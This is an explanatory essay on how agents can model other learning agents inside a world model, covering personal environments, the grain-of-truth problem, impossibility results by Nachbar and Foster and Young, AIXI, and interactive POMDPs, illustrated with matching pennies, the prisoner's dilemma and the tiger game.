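# Modelling other agents inside a world model: why it is hard and what has been tried

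## What it means to put an agent inside a world model

A world model is a predictive model of an agent's surroundings. Given what has happened so far and an action the agent might take, it returns probabilities for what the agent will observe next, and the agent plans by comparing the forecasts for its options. The term is most common in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, but game theorists and philosophers use closely related concepts under other names. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to generalise to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. If so, capable agents have world models even if nobody deliberately built one in.

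Most environments of interest contain other agents. A driver's model of a junction has to include the other drivers, and a trader's model of a market consists mostly of other traders. The usual way to include them is a functional model, which describes how an agent's outputs depend on its inputs without modelling its physical parts. For example, a functional model of a chess player predicts moves from board positions without simulating neurons. Modelling other agents is difficult because, unlike rocks and weather, they may change what they do in response to being modelled.

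### Policies, world models and personal environments

Suppose that time runs in rounds. In each round an agent picks an action from a finite set A and receives a percept from a finite set E, where a percept is an observation together with a numerical reward. The record of all its actions and percepts so far is its history. Write H for the set of possible histories and Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X. Then two functions describe the agent and its world:

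policy π : H → Δ(A)

world model ν : H × A → Δ(E)

A policy takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these definitions, but calls the second function an "environment" and writes it as ν. The real environment and the agent's model of it have the same type, so one can compare them directly. The definitions don't restrict how either function computes its output. A policy may ignore the history or run an elaborate learning algorithm on it.

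With several agents there is one shared environment, σ. It takes the joint history and one action from each agent, and returns a distribution over lists of percepts, one percept for each agent. No single agent sees all of that. But combining σ with the other agents' policies turns the large object back into a small one. For two players who see each other's moves, the chance that player 1 receives percept e after history h and action a is

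ν₁(e | h, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | h) · σ(e | h, a, b)

where b runs over player 2's possible actions. (If player 2 has seen things that player 1 has not, player 1 also averages over what those things might be, weighted by their probability given player 1's own history.) Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call ν₁ player 1's personal environment; Leike and colleagues call it the subjective environment. It has exactly the type of an ordinary world model, which is the attraction: every tool for one agent alone in one world applies again, with player 2 now part of the dynamics.

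In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that the personal environment does not depend on the agent's own policy. The history already records player 1's actions, so the probabilities with which player 1 took them cancel out. The personal environment does depend on player 2's policy, π₂, and the cancellation works with π₂ held fixed. If player 2 arrived at π₂ by forecasting player 1's policy, π₁, then a player 1 with a different policy would have faced a different π₂, and so a different personal environment.

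### Two games

Two small games recur in this literature. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The matcher earns 1 if the sides agree, the mismatcher earns 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. (The matcher's payoff stands first in each cell.)

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with a common interest:

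| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other players' given policies. An epsilon-best response falls short of that by at most a small amount, epsilon. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore the best response to any policy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if both cooperated.

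Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players pick a definite side, because in each of the four possible outcomes the loser would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation the better choice, as the personal environment shows. If the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, and a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, with γ below 1, then always cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ). Always defecting is worth 3 in the first round plus γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so cooperating does at least as well whenever γ is 1/2 or more. The opponent reacts to the agent's actions even though it is a fixed function of the history, with no beliefs or aims.

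### A biased coin, and an opponent who learns

Let the matcher play against a machine that shows heads 70% of the time, whatever he does. He does not know the bias. A Bayesian agent handles this by starting from a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which he gives some positive probability, and a prior, which is how he spreads his belief over them before play. Here the class has two members, "heads 70% of the time" and "heads 30% of the time", each with prior 1/2. After every percept he multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that it gave to that percept, and rescales so that the weights sum to 1:

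new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

where ξ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, and also serves as his overall forecast. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount. After seven heads and three tails the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and he puts the chance of heads next time at about 69%. His best response is to show heads every time, for 0.7 a round. (Showing heads 70% of the time, which people sometimes find natural, earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.)

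A person who learns now replaces the machine. For the first 100 rounds he always shows heads, while she shows heads 70 times out of habit. Then she notices what he is doing and shows tails in every round after that. By then his odds are (7/3)⁴⁰ in favour of the heads-heavy coin. Each tail removes one factor of 7/3, so he keeps showing heads and losing for 40 rounds, until the two hypotheses are equally likely again. Over the 140 rounds he has earned 70, or 0.5 a round, the same average he could expect from tossing his own coin. If he now switches to tails, she can learn that too.

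He applied the rule correctly, but his class held only two coins and she is neither, so the frequency he had correctly learned stopped being true because he acted on it.

When other agents change their policies, the environment each agent faces changes too, which is called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts learning algorithms by how they cope with it, which earlier surveys had not done explicitly. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning from the past. Standard model-free reinforcement learning does more of what worked before, which is sound if the future resembles the past, but it often doesn't when other agents are also learning. They want agents to learn from a predicted future instead.

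A policy is a function of the whole history, so in this sense the mismatcher never changed hers. Her policy was always to show heads 70% of the time until the other player's habit became obvious, and then to exploit it. A learning algorithm is also a fixed function from histories to actions. Her behaviour did change from round to round, and that behaviour is all a model with no memory can represent. Meulemans and colleagues rely on this point. Bayesian prediction does not require stationarity, provided the hypothesis class contains the true environment, including the other agents' learning. Game theorists call a condition of this kind a grain of truth, and it is hard to meet when the other agents are learners of the same sort.

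### Two functional models of an agent

One functional model of another agent is a policy, a fixed map from histories to actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, describes two uses for models of other agents. The modelling agent can use predicted actions in its planning, or, if the model predicts only a general class of behaviour, it can pick a precomputed strategy that works well against that class. A policy is a complete model in principle, but it is hard to learn. Before the eleventh round of matching pennies there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, over a million, and a single run of the game passes through just one of them. Nobody can fill in such a table from observation, so the modeller has to assume some structure, and treating the opponent as a biased coin assumes the wrong kind.

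The other functional model is a decision rule, which takes the agent's own world model and goals and returns a policy. In a post of the same name, Scott Garrabrant proposes *(A → B) → A* as the type signature of agency. The inner arrow, A → B, is a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and the agent turns such a model into an action. Argmax, which takes a function from actions to numbers and returns the action with the highest number, has this type.

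If the mismatcher believes that the matcher will show heads with probability q, she expects a payoff of q from showing tails and 1 − q from showing heads, so she shows tails whenever q is above 1/2. The same reasoning predicts her move for any belief she might hold, and it still works when the game changes. If she gets a bonus of 0.5 for showing heads, win or lose, she will show tails only if q is above 0.75. Someone who had only tabulated her past moves would need many new rounds to find that out.

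If the other agent may change its behaviour, a modeller therefore needs the decision rule to predict what it would do under new conditions, because the map records only what it did under the old ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by the same difference. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the boiler so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, whereas a person would soon reverse the rule. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats from functional agency for the same reason, but includes robotic grippers that adjust their policy when one of their parts becomes less responsive.

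The decision rule has its own drawback, which is that it needs the world model the other agent actually has, however wrong that model may be. *riffing on the agent type*, a later post on Garrabrant's signature, distinguishes two easily confused readings, one in which the agent takes in a belief about how actions lead to outcomes and one in which it takes in the real configuration of the world. To predict the mismatcher, we have to set q to her belief about the matcher, and his true frequency matters only as far as she has noticed it.

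Behaviour doesn't reveal the inputs either. A single tails shows little more than that her q was probably above 1/2. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes a similar point about goals. In its example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her own observations and intensely dislike observing herself go in. She would act the same either way, so the post resorts to choosing the simpler description. That seems a reasonable guess, but a modeller who guesses wrong will find out only when circumstances change, and the decision rule was supposed to help in those cases.

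Here q is a belief about the matcher. To predict her, he must model her model of him, and if she reasons the same way, her model of him contains her model of his model of her. The fixed map was only a table, so it did not show these nested models. Garrabrant notes that two agents of his type in one game form a cycle, which makes sense only if the arrows lose information.

### What the separation of agent from environment hides

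All the definitions so far separate the agent from its environment, with actions passing from the agent to the environment and percepts passing back. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a loop in which the environment's state determines what the agent observes, the observation determines the agent's internal state, the internal state determines its action, and the action changes the environment. The term "Cartesian" comes from Descartes, who separated mind from matter. The post acknowledges that the boundary is part of the model and does not exist in reality.

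*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent outside its environment with one inside it. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The second, Emmy, is inside the environment she is trying to influence and has no function to feed actions into. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Her action is one more fact about that world, and it is unclear what it means for her to choose the best of several actions when only one of them will happen.

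The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with short programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Game theory deals with many agents at once, so it cannot make each of them larger than the world. Instead, it splits the world into agents and non-agents and treats the agents specially, which Demski and Garrabrant call "almost as bad" as Alexei's arrangement. Nash equilibrium keeps the players' beliefs consistent by assuming that each player knows what the others will do, but it does not explain how they might have learned it.

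Put a second Emmy into the environment, and the personal-environment formula runs into three difficulties.

The other agent may not fit in the model. An agent cannot hold an exact copy of a world that contains the agent itself, and it will do little better at modelling another agent of its own size. AIXI has this problem because it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so a world containing a second AIXI is outside its hypothesis class. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents that model each other cannot both meet that requirement.

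The players' models may refer to each other without end. If one player's policy is a known program, another player can predict it by running the program, as long as the program halts. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that if all the players try this, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and nobody ever moves. Their example is the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison from what Westley will think Vizzini thinks. The scene has the structure of matching pennies. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No definite map can be right, though a map that gives only probabilities might be.

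One's own action may also be evidence about the other agent. In the formula for ν₁, player 2's action b depends on the history and not on a, the action that player 1 is about to take. That is plausible for strangers but false for two copies of one program in the prisoner's dilemma, which always act alike, so only the outcomes worth 2 each and 1 each can occur. The same reasoning can apply to inexact copies. If player 2 matches player 1's action with probability p, whichever action that is, then player 1's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 3 − 2p if it defects, so cooperation is better when p is above 0.75. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarity will be common among AI systems, since many of them are instances of one base model. To account for this, they build agents that forecast their own actions together with everyone else's.

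Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should count this evidence. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and a player's defection does not cause the twin to defect, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, which here is cooperation. Leaving a out of π₂ builds the causal view into the formula for ν₁ without any argument for it.

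## Two Bayesian learners who must predict each other

The matcher failed to predict the mismatcher because his hypothesis class held only two biased coins, and her policy was neither. The natural fix is to enlarge the class to include any policy the other agent might have, even if that agent is also a Bayesian learner.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat one game forever, see each other's actions, know their own payoffs, and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow, then the players learn to predict each other. From some round on, they play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't have to assume at the start that the others are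 playing an equilibrium, or even that they are rational.

### Why a grain of truth is enough

Write μ for a player's true personal environment and w for the weight that his prior gives to it. Since μ is one of the hypotheses averaged in his overall forecast ξ, for every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h)

where ξ(h) and μ(h) are the probabilities of all the percepts in h, given the actions. It follows that ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) is never more than ln(1/w). This logarithm adds up, round by round, how much better μ forecast the percepts than ξ did. Its expected value in a single round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth, which is never negative. So the player's expected errors over the whole infinite game add up to at most ln(1/w).

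If w is one in a million, that total is 13.8. In matching pennies, each round in which his forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so he should expect fewer than 700 such rounds however long the game lasts. Once everybody's forecasts are accurate, a best response to the forecasts is nearly a best response to how the others actually play, so players who best respond to their forecasts are roughly in equilibrium.

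The bound covers only what happens in play. Two players who cooperate out of fear of retaliation never find out whether it would have come, so they can be wrong about it forever. The players must also know the game. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who has to learn the game as well may never act optimally, even with a grain of truth. If he believes that some action could do permanent damage, he avoids it and never gets the evidence that would correct him.

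### A class that contains its own best responses

The theorem is useful only if some class of policies meets its condition for all the players at once. Each player's policy is a best response to his prior, so the class must contain the best responses to priors over that same class. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is called the grain-of-truth problem.

Wyeth and colleagues retell a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, set in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let gₜ be the policy that cooperates before round t and defects from round t on, unless either player defects earlier, in which case it defects forever after. Game theorists call this response to defection a grim trigger. Here t can be any round or infinity, and g∞ never defects first. The class consists of all these policies, and each player's prior gives some weight to every one of them.

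Any best response to such a prior is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, and the best reply to certain defection is to defect. Until then both players have only cooperated, so the history gives only the round number, and a player's only choice is when to defect first, if ever.

For example, take the payoffs from before and let a reward one round later count 0.9 times as much. Player 1 puts probability p on g₁₀ and nearly all the rest on g∞. If player 1 plays g₉, it defects one round before g₁₀ would and gets 3 in round 9 and 1 in each later round, a discounted total of 12 from round 9 on. If it plays g∞, and so never defects first, the total is 20 against g∞ and 10.1 against g₁₀ (2 in round 9, 0 in round 10, then 1 a round). So player 1 plays g₉ if p is above about 0.81 and g∞ otherwise.

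If both players are pessimistic in this way, they end up defecting forever, and if neither is, they cooperate forever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, and both satisfy the theorem. The players' priors determine which outcome they reach, and so whether they earn 1 or 2 a round.

### Why larger classes fail

Leike and colleagues note that if tit-for-tat is added to this class, a player's best response can fall outside it. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose player 1 reaches round 10 without any defections and now gives probability 3/4 to g₁₀ and 1/4 to tit-for-tat. Defecting from now on is worth 10.5, and cooperating until the other player defects is worth 11.75. Player 1 can get 12.3 by defecting once and checking what the other player did in that round. If the other player also defected, they are following g₁₀, and player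 1 keeps defecting. If they cooperated, they are following tit-for-tat, and player 1 returns to cooperating and accepts one defection in return. This plan is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so it is not in the enlarged class.

Player 2 now has a reason to add the plan to its own class. Once player 2 gives the plan some weight, its best response may change, and player 1's class should then include the new response, and so on. The class of all policies contains every best response, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many members.

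In matching pennies, the process cannot stop as long as the policies are deterministic. Suppose each player's class contains the other's actual policy, and neither player looks beyond the current round. By the argument above, each comes to predict the other's next action correctly and with near certainty. Each then picks the side that wins against that action, but only one player can win a round. So no pair of classes of deterministic policies can contain both players' best responses.

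Putting randomised policies into the class does not solve this by itself. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider two players who each believe that the other is tossing a coin whose unknown bias could take any value. The best response to that belief is almost always to choose one side with certainty. The matcher shows the side he has seen more often and the mismatcher shows the side she has seen less often, so neither player is randomising as the other believes.

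If the players start with even beliefs and show heads when indifferent, the matcher shows three heads, then seven tails, then eleven heads, then fifteen tails, with each run longer than the last. In the long run both players show heads about half the time, as in the equilibrium, and both forecasts settle near 50%. Each next move is certain, but the player who has to predict it still gives it a probability of about 50%. An outside observer who had only a table of frequencies would miss this and conclude that the players had found the equilibrium.

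### AIXI and a second AIXI

AIXI's model class contains all computable environments, and an environment whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight w of about 2^−ℓ. If the true environment has a program of 100 bits, ln(1/w) is about 69, so AIXI's expected errors add up to at most about 69. The environment may contain other agents, including ones that learn, as long as a program can compute what they do.

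Matching pennies helps to explain why no program can compute AIXI itself. If a forecaster is a computer program, a mismatcher can run it on the history so far and then show whichever side it gives the lower probability. This mismatcher is also computable, and the forecaster never gives her next action a probability above 50%. So no computable forecaster can learn to predict every computable opponent. AIXI can, so no program produces its forecasts. AIXI's choices, which depend on the forecasts, are not computable either, so a second AIXI is outside the first one's class.

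This removes the guarantee but doesn't make failure certain. If two AIXIs playing the prisoner's dilemma settled into permanent defection, each would see only defections from then on. A very short program can produce that sequence, so both would predict it well. In matching pennies, the opponent's moves may not follow such a simple pattern.

The difficulty remains even when computing power is limited. Suppose an agent considers a thousand possible opponents, each of which needs up to a million steps of computation per move. If it runs them all side by side, it needs about a billion steps per move, which exceeds the limit it assumed for its opponents. Another agent can raise its limit to a billion steps to include the first, but then its own moves take longer still. A cleverer method than running every hypothesis might narrow the gap but can't close it, because a mismatcher that runs the forecaster's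 program needs only slightly more steps than the forecaster does. If two agents have equal computing power and each tries to consider every opponent with up to that much power, they will leave each other out.

### Nachbar's conditions

AIXI's problem is about computation, but a similar conflict arises without any assumptions about computation. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found an obstacle to using Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that caution and optimisation lead to equilibrium in the long run. The theorem would show this if cautious players, who rule out very little at the start, always learned to predict each other. The journal version followed in 1997, and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) generalised the result.

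Wyeth and colleagues set it out as a list of conditions that no class of policies P can meet together:

| Condition | What it requires | A class that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions when both follow policies in P | All policies |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a policy in P, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another policy in P | The grim triggers |
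| Purity | For some fixed ε above 0, every randomised policy in P has a deterministic companion in P, and always gives the companion's action a probability above ε | A fair coin and nothing else |
| Consistency | Each player has an ε-best response in P | Coins of every bias |

The result applies to repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. Committing to a single action must also guarantee a player less than he could get by replying to the opponent's choice. Matching pennies meets both conditions. A player who always shows heads is guaranteed only 0, while a player who knew the probabilities of the opponent's next action could always expect at least 0.5. The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify in this version, because defecting dominates.

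In matching pennies, the conflict arises roughly as follows. Swapping heads and tails in any deterministic policy for the matcher in P gives a policy for the mismatcher that shows the opposite side in every round, and by symmetry this reversed policy is also in P. By learnability, a matcher who follows the original policy comes to predict a mismatcher who follows the reversed one. He then knows what she will show next but still loses every round, so his policy was not a best response to his beliefs. Purity extends the argument to randomised policies, because if one were a best response, its deterministic companion would have to be nearly as good. So P contains no best response for him, and consistency fails.

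The set of coins of every bias is a concrete example. Each player can learn the bias of any coin, swapping heads and tails turns one coin in the set into another, and for every coin the set also contains one that always lands on its likelier side. Any fixed coin earns an average of 0.5 a round against an opponent whose bias is equally likely to be any value, while a patient player who adapts can approach 0.75. The best response is therefore to adapt, but neither player anticipated that the other might adapt. Nachbar's general result is that if the sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough, neither player anticipates any of the opponent's best responses.

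This shows that no class can meet all of the conditions, but it doesn't prove that Bayesian players can't learn to play an equilibrium. Some ways of dropping a condition are not very interesting. For example, players who consider only a fair coin are in equilibrium from the first round because they assumed it. The learnability condition is the easiest to weaken, though "learnability" seems to me the wrong name for it, since it requires more than learning does in practice. The player must be able to learn every policy in P, including ones that no sensible opponent would follow.

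Norman (2022) uses this to prove that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, and that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. This is plausible given the argument above. A player who wants to mismatch would choose the reversed policy, but when both players want to match, neither would choose it, so they don't need to be able to learn it.

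### Foster and Young's perturbed payoffs

Foster and Young make no assumption about the players' classes, or even that the players are Bayesians. Their players may learn from observed actions in any way and have any degree of patience. The paper does assume a little uncertainty about payoffs. Before the first round, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff. The players know the distribution, but each sees only his or her own amounts. In the paper's illustration, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

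Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. He is willing to randomise only if both sides are worth exactly the same to him, which requires him to think she will show heads with probability 1/2.02, about 0.495. His forecast depends on the history and his initial beliefs but not on his own bonus, since she cannot see the bonus and so cannot react to it. There are finitely many possible histories after any round, so there are only countably many possible forecasts over the whole game. If the bonus is drawn from a continuum, the chance that it makes him exactly indifferent at one of these forecasts is zero. So he never randomises, and by the same reasoning neither does she. The contradiction for deterministic players then applies, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

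This short version assumes that the players care only about the current round. Patient players might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards, so the full proof has to rule that out. If both forecast well over a long stretch, neither can expect to earn much more than by tossing a fair coin, because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If one player were nearly certain to show one side, the other could earn more than that, so both must be randomising throughout the stretch. A player must then get exactly the same expected payoff from two long plans, one that starts with only heads and one that starts with only tails. With his other payoffs held fixed, at most one value of the remaining payoff makes the plans equal, and the probability of drawing that value is again zero.

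The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, with sufficiently small perturbations. For almost all draws of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never comes close to equilibrium. An occasional bad forecast does not count as failure, since the definition of learning only asks that the average squared error go to zero. Foster and Young also extend the result to every finite game if the perturbations follow a normal distribution, but there the failure has only some positive probability. (Normal noise is occasionally large enough to turn any game into one like matching pennies.)

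Together with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this means that in such games at least one player's prior almost always lacks a grain of truth, however carefully the players chose their priors. This problem affects even a player with the best possible beliefs, who knows the exact distribution of tastes among possible opponents and uses his opponent's past play to narrow it down. If half of the remaining types would show heads next, then 50% is the right forecast for an opponent drawn from that group. But his actual opponent has one particular type and is certain to show either heads or tails. Foster and Young count the 50% forecast as an error because they compare it with her actual intention. A player can fail this demanding standard and still meet a weaker one, such as being right about frequencies.

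The result also depends on exact optimisation. Against a fair coin, the matcher with the bonus of 0.02 would expect 0.505 a round from tossing a fair coin himself and 0.51 from always showing heads. To gain that extra 0.005, he gives up the only behaviour that would let both players predict each other. An agent that accepts an epsilon-best response need not give it up, and other methods guarantee good payoffs without a grain of truth. Reflective oracles let agents refer to each other's policies without an endless regress. They keep exact optimisation but escape both impossibility results, because their class violates purity and the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

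## Models of other agents nested to a finite depth

Two players can model each other without an endless regress if they stop after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player treats the other as part of the physical environment. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1 or below, and so on. Each level depends only on the levels below it, so a program can compute best responses from level 0 up. But no player considers an opponent who reasons as deeply as it does.

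The most detailed version of this idea is the interactive POMDP, which extends an older single-agent model (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*).

### One agent and a tiger

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that cannot see the state of its world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation in the new state, and the reward function gives the payoff. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief to

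b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The new belief keeps everything in the agent's history that matters for the future, so the agent can plan from the belief alone.

In the standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If it believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). With one round to go, this is better than listening only if p is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85 and a second raises it to 0.97, so the agent needs to hear both before opening the door is the better choice.

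Suppose a second player can open the doors too, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either player opens one. An ordinary POMDP can include this player only as noise in T, for example as a 10% chance in every round that each door opens. The tiger may then have moved between the two growls, so hearing both raises p only to 0.95. This chance stays at 10% whatever the agent hears, so the agent cannot learn anything about the other player.

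### Adding the other player to the state

In an interactive POMDP, player 1 has beliefs about pairs (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of player 2. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a model as a triple:

m = ⟨h, f, O₂⟩

Here h is the history of player 2's observations, f is a computable policy that acts on such histories, and O₂ describes how the environment produces player 2's observations. So player 1 is uncertain about player 2's policy and what player 2 has seen.

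A subintentional model gives f directly, without any beliefs or goals. It might make every action equally likely or assume fixed but unknown frequencies, as the matcher did with his two coins. A finite-state controller, a small machine with a few internal states, can represent more complicated habits.

An intentional model derives f from player 2's belief and its "frame", which consists of its actions, possible observations, transition and observation functions, rewards and planning horizon. Under this model, player 2 takes the best action given its belief, so the model is a decision rule in the earlier sense. Player 2's belief may include models of player 1, which creates the nesting.

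The framework assumes that players can neither observe nor directly change each other's models. Player 1 can influence what player 2 believes only by changing something that player 2 can observe. With these assumptions, the belief update is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_{s,m} b(s, m) Σ_{a₂} P(a₂ | m) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · O₁(o₁ | s′, a₁, a₂) · P(m′ | m, a₁, a₂, s′)

For each pair (s, m), player 1 solves the model m to predict player 2's action, then works out how both actions would change the physical state. The last factor covers player 2's learning. Player 1 considers everything player 2 might have observed and how each observation would change player 2's belief. Finally, player 1 weights each possibility by how well it fits player 1's own observation, o₁.

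### Two agents and a tiger

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-player version, each player's payoff depends only on which doors that player opens. A player who listens may also hear a creak when the other opens a door, and these sounds are 90% accurate. Suppose player 1 doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that player 2 doesn't know either. Player 2 will then listen, so the tiger stays where it is. Player 1 also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

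| Tiger | Player 2 heard a growl from | Probability before player 1's growl | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Player 1 now thinks there is an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left, and a 74.5% chance that player 2 heard the growl from the left and so has the same belief.

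Suppose player 2 looks only one round ahead. After one growl from either side, it is not sure enough to open a door, so it listens again. Player 1 can work this out, so it knows the tiger has not moved, and a second growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.97, compared with 0.95 under the noise model. In the third round, player 2 will open a door if both of its growls came from the same side, which has a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. The noise model predicts 20%, as it does in every round. If player 1 now hears a creak, the tiger has almost certainly moved, and player 1 should disregard the earlier growls.

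Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared modelling player 2 explicitly with treating it as noise in short games. With one round to play, explicit modelling gains nothing. With two rounds it helps, because player 1 can predict that player 2 will behave differently in the last round. With three rounds it helps more, because player 1 can also keep track of what player 2 has learned.

### What depth costs

If a player considers at most M models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each of three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs. With no limit on the nesting, the players can in general only approach the optimal solution and never finish computing it.

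Even the ordinary POMDPs are hard to solve, because a plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. The single-agent tiger game has two possible observations per round, so a three-round plan consists of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among three actions, and there are 2,187 such plans. Adding creaks raises the number of possible observations per round to six, which gives 43 choices and more than 10²⁰ plans.

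Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replaced exact beliefs with a limited number of sampled guesses about the physical state and the other player's model. Their interactive particle filter works down through the levels, sampling and updating the beliefs at each one. This makes the beliefs more manageable but doesn't address the number of possible plans. Merging models that lead to the same behaviour can also save work. For example, in the last round of the tiger game, all of player 2's possible beliefs fall into three groups, one for each action.

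Outside such small games, someone also has to come up with the models. Player 2's belief about the tiger is a single number, but a person may have beliefs about almost anything, and several recent systems use language models to express them. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes one called LaBToM, in which a language model translates ordinary sentences into logical formulas about beliefs. The system's developers compare these with the beliefs they infer from an agent's actions using a model of a rational agent. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) also combine language models with models of rational agents. A language model can help find good hypotheses, but the planner still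 has to solve each one, and someone still has to choose the depth of nesting.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives a reason not to infer from standard theory-of-mind tests that a language model can replace an explicit model of a rational agent. In a typical test, the subject reads about a character called Sally and predicts where she will look for something. A subintentional model, which attributes no beliefs to Sally, can pass by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". The paper distinguishes passing such a test from planning changes to somebody's beliefs using a causal model of their mind, and concludes that language models can persuade people without being able to plan in this way.

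### Levels that never settle

In matching pennies, adding levels does not bring the players closer to predicting each other. Suppose both players show heads at level 0 and, at each higher level, best-respond to an opponent one level below, as in the simplest form of level-k reasoning.

| Level | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
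| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

At level 4 both players play heads again, and the cycle repeats every four levels. From level 1 up, when two players of the same level meet, one of them is always wrong about the other. At level 2, for example, he correctly expects her to play tails, while she wrongly expects him to play heads and loses.

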